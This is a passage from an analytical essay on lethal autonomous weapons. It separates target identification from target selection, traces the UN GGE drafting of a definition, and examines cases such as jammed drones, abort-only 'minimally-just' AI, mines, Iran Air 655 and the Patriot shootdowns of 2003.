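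The same goes for target recognition. The program that returns 0.99 could run at headquarters, where an officer looks at the picture and orders or refuses a strike, or inside the tank-hunter, where a score that high makes the weapon dive at the vehicle. The two uses can be told apart by what would happen if everybody stopped work the moment the score appeared, because the tank-hunter would still destroy the vehicle, while the program at headquarters would leave it unharmed.

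People can also hold authority without doing much of the work. A general may sign a list of forty targets after reading only the first page. An operator who approves every strike the software proposes, spending two seconds on each, formally has full authority. Both are human decisions under the test of imagining that everybody stops, which is generous because the test shows only who has authority, not how well they use it.

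Delegating a decision here means handing over the authority to make it, but not the responsibility for it. A commander who launches the tank-hunter authorises it to treat a match as final, and can limit that authority to one square, forty minutes or a single strike. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft circulated by the chair of the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) and revised as talks continue, describes weapons that select and engage targets with no operator intervening. It also includes a statement, provisionally agreed by states, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The two are consistent, just as a bank can let software approve loans and still be responsible for the approvals.

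### Knowing what something is and choosing to attack it

So far "selecting a target" has meant choosing a particular person or object. Diplomats and lawyers use the phrase more loosely, and Sari, cited earlier on NATO targeting, tries to clarify what it covers.

He begins with identification, for which he finds at least five meanings in the UN discussions. To "identify" the vehicle under the trees could mean that sensors pick it out from the background, that software matches it with a stored profile, or that it is recognised as the same vehicle somebody chose an hour ago. It could also refer to engineers defining, months earlier, what would count as a tank. Lawyers may mean classifying the vehicle as a military objective, something the law allows an army to attack. All of these produce knowledge, or at least a belief, about what something is.

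In the narrow sense, an attacker who selects a target commits to one course of action in preference to others. Sari finds this usage in the law. In Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, selecting a target means choosing between several military objectives, which somebody must already have identified. The International Criminal Court has likewise mentioned selecting the intended target alongside deciding on the attack.

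An identification score of 0.99 can be judged for accuracy, but the weapon's dive onto the target is an action, judged by whether it is lawful, wise or wasteful. Uncertainty is therefore a matter of identifying the target, and delegation a matter of selecting it for attack. The threshold connects them because it sets the score at which the weapon attacks. This connection helps explain why the two questions are hard to keep apart in a weapon that goes from score to dive in a fraction of a second.

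Neither activity happens at a single moment, however. Both run through the whole NATO procedure, since each choice along the way draws on fresh information. Applied to the tank-hunter, Sari's analysis comes out roughly like this:

| Step | What kind of step it is | Who performs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving enemy tanks as a category of target | Selection | People |
| Building the target profile | Sets the terms for later steps | People |
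| Fixing the threshold, area and time limit | Sets the terms for later steps | People |
| Detecting a tracked vehicle | Identification | Machine |
| Comparing the vehicle with the profile | Identification | Machine |
| Ranking several matches | Selection | Machine |
| Treating a match as approval to attack | Selection | Machine, under the launch order |

Sari concludes that even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, machines perform only part of the identification and part of the selection. He doubts that any deployed weapon could perform the whole process, from discovering unknown targets to checking that they are lawful. The weapon usually cited as a possible example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating troops in 2020. A UN panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that the panel's account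 does not establish that the munition carried out the earlier steps, such as validating its targets, on board.

Sari distinguishes identification from selection, but he recommends a definition of autonomous weapons that combines them, in order to close a loophole. Suppose a weapon counts as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An army could add an operator who approves every target the machine proposes. If "selecting" means giving final approval, the machine no longer selects, and the weapon falls outside the definition however little thought the operator gives each approval.

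One fix is to replace "and" with "or", so that a weapon counts if it either identifies or selects targets by itself before engaging them. Sari argues that this doesn't help. If the machine only identifies targets and people select them, people have picked the target, and the latest UN draft excludes such weapons anyway. The opposite arrangement, in which people identify targets and the machine only selects them, would be odd. Staff would find a vehicle, establish what it was and send the result to a machine, which would approve the attack by applying a rule they had programmed into it. In effect, the machine would engage a target that people had already picked.

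He would therefore drop "identify" and let "select" cover the search, the matching and the choices. The broader term would also cover tasks that fit neither category well, such as checking whether the intelligence about a target is reliable. The question is then which of these tasks people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to the weapon.

This argument is convincing about where to look, since debating "and" versus "or" could not show who chose the vehicle. It seems less successful against the operator who approves everything. That operator still intervenes, whatever "select" covers, and a list of who does what does not measure how much thought went into each step. The broad reading also has a problem. If selection includes choosing the category of target, then no existing weapon selects targets without human intervention, because people always choose the category.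 Any definition built on the broad reading therefore has to exclude that choice from what counts as intervention, and the UN group ended up adding something very close to such an exclusion.

### Seven years of drafting

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. It decides by consensus, so its members can take years to agree on a single verb.

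| Date | What the machine does without human intervention |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement |
| 28 August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| 8 November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| 12 May 2025 | Select and engage |
| 5 September 2025 | Identify, select and engage, with a definition of identification |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select and engage, without that definition |
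| 5 June 2026 | Identify, select and engage |

Most of the changes arose because some delegations feared that a narrow description would leave out dangerous weapons, while others feared that a broad one would include missiles their forces already use lawfully. In early 2025 some delegations that wanted "and" between the functions cited the group's 2019 report in support, but that report uses "or", as Sari notes.

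The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Several states objected that these were separate phases of targeting. The ICRC proposed restoring the word and defining it to mean that the system scans its surroundings for potential targets and matches what it finds against a profile. This reversed the ICRC's position from ten years earlier, when it had defined selecting a target to include detecting, identifying and tracking it.

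Restoring the word "identify" reopened a gap, though. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies its targets without human help, an army could argue that its weapon doesn't count because officers identified the targets when they wrote the profile. The December 2025 draft closed this gap with a new sub-paragraph, which says that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, the chair said the addition was meant to stop "identify" from narrowing the definition.

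Other delegations now worried about homing missiles, because a crew that fires one also relies on its seeker to find the target. In March 2026 the chair added a second sentence, which was then redrafted. Under the June version, sub-paragraph 1A, a weapon can still meet the definition if people design, program or otherwise determine a set of potential targets or the characteristics of that set. It falls outside the definition if the planners, commanders or crew responsible for the attack have themselves picked out "the specific target or group of targets".

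The tank-hunter, sent to attack any enemy tank in its square, is therefore autonomous, however carefully its engineers wrote the target profile. The same aircraft would not be autonomous if it were sent to attack six specific tanks on the ridge road. The diplomats had nearly agreed on this definition. It does not depend on whether the machine has reasons, and a missile would not meet it just because its software branches.

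The group replaced the June draft with a final version on 4 September, and nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is only a working description. It defines the weapons by what they are "capable of" and keeps the two-part rule about profiles and specific targets. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that in November the treaty's member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

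Norway gave examples of specific targets and groups in the session on 1 September (United Nations, 2026). One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members are together in one place at one time. On Norway's reading, enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if an officer has named each of them. Just before the group adopted the text, the chair put a looser understanding on record, according to another United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a formation they have identified, but not a class of targets within which the system works out what to attack.

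A list of three named fighters may pass the chair's test but fail Norway's. Bellaby discusses a nearly identical case, the "personality strike", in which a drone uses facial recognition to find known individuals. He attributes the key decision to the people who drew up the list. That seems right about the choice of victim. The drone might still mistake somebody else for A, but that would be a failure of identification. Norway's reading makes more sense if one also cares about when and where the attack happens. An officer who picks a convoy on an empty road at noon has not obviously chosen to hit it outside a school at three. For this reason, Norway and several other states wanted the exclusion to depend on the circumstances of the engagement as well. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a person who has done so has already made the critical judgement.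 Singapore raised the practical objection that no state can determine the exact circumstances of an attack in advance, because the weather and the enemy's behaviour change.

Sari raises a further problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The June draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final version uses the looser phrase "operating together". In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may validate it as a target, and a third machine may fire. An hour later, they may swap these roles. The "machine" that determines what to attack could then be a temporary combination of parts that nobody specified beforehand.

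### Have people already decided?

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that people delegate any decision to the weapon. On this view, people choose the category (enemy tanks), the area, the time limit and the threshold, and the machine only applies those choices. Whoever sets a rule has decided the cases that fall under it, so people have decided in advance which vehicles the weapon will destroy.

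The philosopher Michael Robillard has made the best-known argument for this view. He criticizes the idea of a "responsibility gap", which goes back to *Killer Robots*, where Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that critics who rely on the gap incoherently imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. He says the weapon is either a real agent, which bears responsibility and may have rights, or a human institution in physical form, like an office procedure built into a machine. In a shorter version, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference whether software or a building full of workers carries out the procedure.

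An opinion piece, *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, offers a thought experiment in which a group of people replace a weapon's software and carry out the same steps by hand. The programmers wrote their intentions into those steps, and the procedure is the same either way, so the piece questions why running it on a computer should make the decision the machine's. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) also treats these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made, but it holds that how a decision is carried out still matters morally.

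Robillard's dilemma works well against anyone who thinks that the machine judges but cannot answer for its judgements. It does not rule out that a machine can settle which targets are attacked without judging. In a draft lottery, the drum is plainly not an agent and the officials who run the lottery are responsible for it, but none of them picked the young man whose number came up. The thought experiment has the same limit. Clerks ordered to send a missile whenever a form scores above 95 exercise no discretion, but their commander has still authorised the office to settle which vehicles are targeted, just as if a computer ran the same procedure. Robillard was arguing about responsibility, and he did not need to go as far as claiming that nobody delegates anything.

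That claim depends on each of its premises, including the premise that people choose the category of target. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. This is surely correct for a weapon like the Harpy, which has a library of radar signatures, but it is less clear for software that learns from examples. Engineers give such a program pictures labelled "tank", and it finds its own way of telling them from other pictures. The radar network that Shaya tested had learned a good deal from the ground around the vehicles, so if an army used it to target tanks, the network's category would differ somewhat from the one the army intended.

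It may also be hard to identify which people made the choice. A reader who replied to Robillard's shorter piece pointed out that programming a weapon to learn and programming it to fire based on what it has learned are separate steps, and neither alone is enough to produce an attack. Bellaby agrees with Robillard that humans remain responsible, but finds this troubling because they must answer for choices they could neither control nor reasonably predict.

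Setting the threshold is also a grave human choice, because a setting of 0.5 instead of 0.95 could get the quarry driver killed. But the threshold only determines how much risk of error the army will accept for anybody who enters the square. The team that set it had never heard of the driver, and on another day the same setting would have led the weapon to kill or spare somebody else.

A machine applies only what people chose, in the sense that its software does what its code and inputs make it do. But applying a category can still require judgement, and how much depends on the category. Matching a radar's emissions against a library takes very little. Identifying an "enemy tank" takes more, since the tank may be a wreck, or the army's own troops may have captured it that morning. Some categories depend almost entirely on judgement. In what US officials call a signature strike, as Bellaby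 describes it, the attackers do not know who the targets are and go by a pattern of behaviour that they associate with militants. Several men loading a lorry at night may fit the pattern. To work out whether they are fighters or farmers, somebody has to know the district and consider what else they might be doing.

For radars, a defender can fairly reply that people exercised this judgement beforehand, when they decided that certain measurable features were a good enough guide. For the men with the lorry, the officials judged a pattern, and they may have judged it well. But if the weapon strikes, it settles the case of these particular men without anyone, or the machine itself, having judged it. For the same reason, it helps little to know that a whole class of object is a lawful target. As Sari says of rocket launchers, their being military objectives does not show that the object the sensor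 has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

The remaining premise is that whoever lays down a rule has decided every case under it. A person can order an attack without knowing which individual the weapon will hit and still not delegate the decision to kill. An artillery officer who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, but nobody would say the officer has delegated the decision to the shells, because the officer chose the trench and the shells go where they are aimed. The tank-hunter's commander doesn't know who will be hit either, but here the machine still has to select a target after the last human choice. An objection to the premise should therefore rest on that remaining selection rather than on whether anyone knows the victim's identity.

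A comparison with human subordinates supports the same conclusion. Suppose a general orders pilots to destroy any enemy tank in the square. The general has fixed the category and the area, and the pilots apply them. If the order itself decided every case, the pilots would decide nothing, yet a court would still ask a pilot who bombed an excavator to explain why. Most people would say that the general had left the choice of particular vehicles to the pilots. The defender may answer that pilots can refuse or interpret an order, while a machine cannot. That difference in who can judge is real, but it gives no reason to think that the general leaves less open by giving the same order to a machine.

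People decide whether to attack, what kind of target to attack, and how much risk of error to accept. They delegate only the choice of one vehicle over another, and how much of that choice they delegate varies. If scouts have seen a single tank in the square and nothing else that could match the profile, an order to destroy any tank there comes close to picking that tank, much as a crew does when it fires a homing missile with one ship in view. If the square holds a dozen tanks and a working quarry, and the weapon has forty minutes of flying time, the order leaves much of the choice to the machine.

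## Cases that separate the two

A weapon may continue or stop when its information is poor, whether a person or the machine selects the target. Weapons with all four combinations of these features either exist or could be built with current engineering.

| | Carries on when unsure | Stops when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person selects the target | A drone that loses its radio link and flies on to the vehicle its operator chose | A bomb that calls off an ordered strike if it detects a red cross |
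| The machine selects the target | A mine | A search weapon that aborts below its threshold |

People who object to delegation object to the cases in the bottom row, including the mine. The mine is also in the left-hand column, where people who worry mainly about mistakes have most to fear.

### A drone that loses its link

An operator picks out a vehicle on a drone's video feed and locks the drone onto it, but then jamming cuts the radio link. In Ukraine, jamming has made thousands of drones crash before they reached a target, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* describes newer models that lock onto an image of the target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Trench Art, which reports on the war, dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for small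 short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing ones. Russia also has drones with this kind of guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that the developers of one Russian attack drone describe it as striking by itself once operators have determined the target.

The operator chose the vehicle, so nobody has delegated that choice to the drone. Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike, and that is true of a drone used this way. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls what exists now "task-level autonomy", meaning that software tracks the target and steers.

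When a drone loses its link to the operator, it can still track the selected vehicle with the same confidence, but nobody can act on new information. A bus may pull up beside the vehicle, or the crew may climb out with their hands raised, and an operator who could still see and steer would turn the drone away. A drone that flies on carries out the last order as if it were still valid. The operator's selection of the vehicle would have been the same if the designers had programmed the drone to ditch in an empty field when the link failed.

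A person's choice of target can also be uncertain. The pilot in The Gaze's report hit what "appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away.

In a variant of this case, the chosen vehicle drives behind a barn, and the drone loses sight of it and hits a similar vehicle in the next yard instead. This could have happened in two ways, which would look identical to an observer.

The tracking software may have mistaken the second vehicle for the first. If so, the operator still chose the target, and the machine failed to identify it correctly.

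Or the designers may have given the drone a rule to attack another vehicle of the same type if the chosen one disappears. Then the drone worked as intended, and nobody chose the vehicle it hit. The operator's choice only brought the drone to the right village, and the exemption for specific targets in sub-paragraph 1A would no longer apply. The drone has the same airframe, warhead and response to a lost link as before, and differs only in having permission to substitute one target for another. An investigator could not discover this from the wreckage and would need to see the code or the orders.

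Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the tracker follows whatever most resembles the last image, and crews know that in a column of similar lorries it often ends up on the wrong one. A commander who sends the drone at the third lorry of ten, not caring which it hits, has in practice left the choice among the ten to the drone. Accepting a known error is much like permitting it, so poor handling of uncertainty can become delegation, but only if the commander knows about the error and accepts it. If the commander used the same tracker only against vehicles standing alone, there would be no choice to delegate.

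Software that recognises types of equipment makes it easier to build a weapon that substitutes one target for another. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites an official account that onboard computers in Ukraine's long-range drones take over for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. This could help a drone find the one launcher that planners chose from a satellite picture, but it could also let the drone attack any launcher it finds.

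### A weapon that can only stop

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, software that can only call off a strike. A person picks the target, and the order to attack comes from outside the weapon. On the way to the target, the software checks for a short, fixed list of things that attackers must spare: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, and people who are surrendering or already out of the fight. If it detects one of these unexpectedly, it aborts the strike.

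A bomb whose software can only abort a strike does not choose whom to attack, however sophisticated the software is. If an officer orders a strike on what he believes is a barracks and the seeker detects a large red cross on the roof, the software aborts the strike and the building survives. If the seeker had detected nothing, the bomb would have hit the building the officer chose.

The list of protected things doesn't specify how likely a red cross must be before the weapon aborts, and that setting determines whether the weapon really stops under uncertainty. If the harm of a wrongful strike (H) is twenty times the benefit of a correct one (B), the threshold rule allows a strike only when the target is more than about 95% likely to be lawful. The weapon should therefore abort when there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the target is a hospital. If engineers instead required 95% certainty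 of a red cross before aborting, the weapon would continue the strike in nearly all uncertain cases and would belong in the left-hand column of the table.

The short list also leaves out civilians who are not marked by a protected symbol. An excavator has no such symbol, so if an operator ordered a strike on the vehicle under the trees, this software would not stop it, and the quarry driver would die. The same problem affects one of Galliott and Scholz's own examples, a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it. A passenger train carries no red cross, so to save it the software would have to recognise civilians in general, which is a much harder problem and the one they hoped to avoid.

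Critics of Galliott and Scholz worry mainly about cheating, since a tank crew could paint a red cross on its turret to avoid attack. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, the forbidden trick of feigning protected status, and that the weapon reacts only to protected things the planners did not expect. Planners who know about a false cross can account for it beforehand. This seems a workable answer to cheating, but the software guards against confident mistakes less well than against surprises, because planners who wrongly believe that a real hospital is a disguised headquarters could account for its cross too.

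Paint might also fool the software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified every picture of it as a speed limit sign. The researchers had cropped the pictures by hand. Another team used a program that first finds the sign in the scene, as a weapon's seeker would have to, and got no errors from the same signs. That is reassuring about this particular trick, but Galliott and Scholz say more research is needed.

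### A search weapon and a mine

Some weapons already in service can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and loitering munitions like the Harpy. The tank-hunter with a threshold of 0.95 belongs in the same group, and it shows that handling uncertainty well does little to return the choice to a human.

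Suppose engineers improve the tank-hunter until it never mistakes anything else for an enemy tank and always aborts when civilians are close by. Twelve tanks are in the square, and the weapon can destroy one. It kills the crew by the stream if it starts its search in the north, or the crew on the ridge if it starts in the south. The direction of the search, which somebody may have picked to save fuel, determines which crew dies. Since all twelve tanks are lawful targets, it may not matter morally which one the weapon hits, but no person made the choice.

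Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also do not treat accuracy as decisive. They describe five levels of control, from a human who selects every target to a program that selects and attacks targets based on goals fixed at the start. They hold that the last level is incompatible with meaningful human control, and they make no exception for weapons that rarely err. They are more lenient when planners already know and have mapped the targets, because people have then in effect made the targeting decisions. In their view, how much human control a weapon needs depends partly on what it searches for, where it searches and whether it loiters.

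The mine has the opposite qualities. It goes off when enough weight presses on it, whether the weight belongs to a soldier or a farmer. It makes no estimates, so it would be odd to call it "unsure". Its weight threshold is at most a crude filter. A person on foot is far too light to set off a mine meant for tanks, but a loaded bus may be heavy enough. Some mines also have a timer. Scholz and Galliott note in *AI in Weapons* that the United States stayed out of the treaty against landmines and chose instead to give up mines that cannot destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. A timer limits how many people a mine can endanger, but it doesn't help the mine distinguish soldiers from civilians.

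There are decent reasons to think that soldiers who lay a mine do not delegate a decision to it. The mine does not search for targets or compare them. It stays where the soldiers put it and goes off when the victim steps on it. Similarly, we would not say that a hunter who digs a pit has delegated the choice of prey to the pit.

The reasons for counting a mine as a case of delegation seem a little stronger. The soldiers who laid it did not choose the victim, who is determined by the device's response to a physical signal. The tank-hunter may not compare candidates either, if it attacks the first match it meets. A mine also does a job that a sentry could do. A sentry on the same path would look at whoever came along and decide whether to shoot, and an army that uses a mine instead replaces that decision with a trigger. If delegation only requires that a device settles who is attacked after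 the last human choice, a mine is a minimal case of it. If delegation requires handing over a task that involves telling one thing from another, an anti-tank mine barely qualifies and a mine that any footstep sets off does not. Either way, the mine is evidence against the idea that delegation began with sophisticated software, because people have long left the choice of victim to devices that handle uncertainty worse than any weapon with a camera.

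### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. But according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire, and only he and one other officer had authority to release weapons.

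The crew believed that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that warplanes also used. An operator picked up a single military transponder signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground there, and announced an F-14. Shortly before the launch, a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending as it approached, but the ship's data tapes show that it was climbing throughout. General George Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the investigation, thought the most likely explanation was stress, which can lead people to reject data that contradicts their expectations. *The Vicennes incident* explores another possibility, that somebody confused the computer's track number for the airliner with that of a different aircraft.

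The task force had decided in advance how to handle doubt about an aircraft's identity. Its internal directives required ships to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the Airbus was a presumed enemy before anybody mentioned an F-14. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who also reviewed the case, wrote that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft the same way even without the false identification. He thought the captain could suspect it until somebody proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". Crist ordered a correction to the labelling rule.

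The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but the chairman thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have decided the outcome, because even at its true height the aircraft was close enough to attack the ship. If the chairman was right, better information about height might not have saved the passengers, and the standing presumption contributed more to their deaths than the crewman's mistake. That seems plausible, although Rogers did not simply follow the presumption. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because he had no electronic evidence that the aircraft was a warplane, and he fired when it was about nine miles away.

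The Department of Defense report states that the Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. The system's data were accurate, but the crew misread or ignored them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go beyond the investigation's findings in their account of these events, in which the system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

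### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it seemed to be heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Here too, people made the final decision, but nearly all the information they relied on came from the machine.

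Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, and the Tornado did not answer. The computer's criteria treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and that the Patriot battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

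(The inquiry says that the battery was operating "autonomously", but it means that the crew were cut off from their headquarters, not that the Patriot chose its own target.)

The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of it conflict over who decided to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

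*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led an Army study of operator vigilance after the shootdowns. After the Tornado was shot down, he says, commanders wanted a second check before firing, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher that becomes ready fires at any current threat. A Patriot missile flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

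According to Central Command, people chose to fire because of a false belief, as on the Vincennes. Hawley says nobody chose to fire, and that the officer gave an order that had the effect of authorising the machine to do so, apparently because the officer did not know this or had forgotten it under pressure. Scharre accepts Hawley's version, but partly on the basis of correspondence with him, so this adds little independent support. Hawley's version explains more. The Central Command summary does not explain why trained operators at three sites mistook a jet for a much faster missile, whereas radar interference would account for a track that looked like a missile. If Hawley is right, the precaution meant to give people time for doubt failed because the order to get ready also authorised the machine to fire.

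The battlefield made mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Friendly aircraft were far more common here than school buses are in Trumbull's example. The Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which never came. But it found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles, that at least eight of the engagements succeeded, and that none of the missiles killed anybody. If the batteries had refused every doubtful shot, they would have risked letting some of those missiles through.

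### Is holding fire also a lethal decision?

In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, and 28 people died, according to an American audit quoted by The Register (2004). A tracking fault caused the failure, but a decision to hold fire would have led to the same deaths, so anyone who calls firing a lethal decision should be able to explain why holding fire is not one.

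Part of the answer is that holding fire usually leaves later choices to other people. If the tank-hunter spares a real tank, its crew may go on to shell a village, but they could also retreat or surrender, or another weapon may hit them first. The machine has let this tank survive for now without settling that any particular villager dies.

A missile already in the air is different, because nobody else has to decide anything before it lands. Suppose a defence system has one interceptor left and two missiles coming, one towards a city and the other towards a village. If the software intercepts the missile aimed at the city, the villagers will probably die because of its choice, although it has attacked no one. Delegating a lethal decision has so far meant letting a machine choose whom to attack, so this case falls outside that definition. But the software is still choosing who lives, and an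 objection based only on machines deciding who dies should apply here too.

Three arrangements assign the power to pick a target and the power to stop an attack in different ways. In the minimally-just weapon, a machine can veto a human order. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", as Galliott and Scholz describe it, uses formal logic to check each lethal action that the machine's own tactical software proposes against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. In a supervised weapon, such as the Patriot in its automatic mode, the machine fires unless a person halts the engagement.

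| Arrangement | Who or what picks the target | Who or what can call off the strike | If no stop comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally-just AI | Person | Machine | The weapon strikes the person's target |
| Arkin's governor | Machine | Machine | The weapon strikes the machine's target |
| Supervised weapon | Machine | Person | The weapon strikes the machine's target |

Each arrangement includes a way to stop an attack, and a loose description such as "humans and machines share the decision" would fit both the first and the last. The arrangements differ in whose choice of target the weapon carries out if neither a person nor the machine stops it. A stricter governor would make the second arrangement safer without giving any person a say in which target it hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the third mainly for defending places or vehicles with people in them.

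A veto can turn into selection if the original order is broad enough. Suppose an officer examines twelve vehicles and orders a strike on each, and the software calls off eleven because it detects red crosses. The officer still chose the twelfth. Now suppose the officer orders strikes on "all vehicles in the depot" without looking at them, relying on the software to rule out the wrong ones. The software does the same filtering, but now it alone has distinguished the twelfth vehicle from the rest. Galliott and Scholz's short list of vetoes makes this unlikely in their design, but a very broad order combined with a governor that can veto almost anything would amount to an autonomous weapon.

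Most people think that killing somebody is worse than failing to prevent a death, and this supports stopping in case of doubt. How much worse would it have to be? A student presentation published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) puts the cost of wrongly launching a Patriot at fewer than ten deaths and the cost of wrongly not launching at possibly thousands. Real numbers are smaller, so take the two who died in the Tornado and the 28 at Dhahran. Let p be the probability that a track is an enemy missile, and assume that a launch always hits. If all deaths count equally, firing is better when

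28p > 2(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7%. At that threshold a battery would accept shooting down fourteen friendly aircraft to stop one missile. Few commanders would. Their objection may partly be about losing aircraft, but most people would also feel that the fourteen crews have a special complaint against the battery that killed them.

That complaint can go into the sum. Suppose a death that the battery causes counts k times as much as a death that it fails to prevent. The threshold becomes

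2k / (2k + 28)

With k at 10, the threshold rises to 42%. To reach the 95% used for the tank-hunter, k would have to be 266. It is hard to believe that one wrongful killing matters as much as 266 deaths that a battery could have prevented, especially when preventing them is the battery's purpose. Soldiers who rely on the battery have a stronger claim to its protection than strangers would have to a passer-by's help. The asymmetry between killing and refraining is real, but it does not justify the same threshold for missile defence as for hunting tanks near a quarry.

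Vetoes involve the same trade-off. Imagine 1,000 ordered strikes, ten of which would unexpectedly hit something protected. The veto software stops nine of those ten, but it also stops 5% of the other 990, or about 50 lawful strikes. With H at 20B, the nine correct refusals avoid harm worth 180B and the 50 wrongful ones give up 50B, so the software does more good than harm. But if each wrongful refusal also causes harm M to people the strike would have protected, then on these invented figures the software does more harm than good once M is above about 2.6B. Crews who saw that more than five in six refusals were wrong might also find a way to turn the software off.

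The Vincennes case shows how hard the trade-off can be. A veto on firing missiles at any climbing aircraft with an ordinary air-traffic transponder signal would have saved 290 people. But attackers could have exploited the same rule to approach American ships. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs similarly wrote that a hostile pilot could easily use that signal as camouflage.

Time often matters more than the moral difference between killing and refraining. A commander who holds fire on a tank may get another chance in ten minutes, but nobody can undo a strike on a quarry driver. That is a good reason to make stopping the default for weapons that search for targets, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much worse killing is. The reason is much weaker for weapons that defend against missiles. The MIT presentation gives flight times of three to seven minutes for Iraq's missiles, so a crew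 that waits too long loses its chance to fire, even if it never decided against firing.

After White's death, the US military changed the default. By Hawley's account, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This protected friendly pilots, but he thinks it left the batteries unable to respond in time to ballistic missiles and so effectively took them out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

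As with deferral, giving a person the power to refuse helps only if that person knows something the machine does not. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right; Scharre recounts that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's reason was good whatever the outcome, and it came from outside the system's data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the power to refuse, but with a minute, a symbol on a screen and no direct line to headquarters, they had almost nothing to base a refusal on.

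## Why the two are confused

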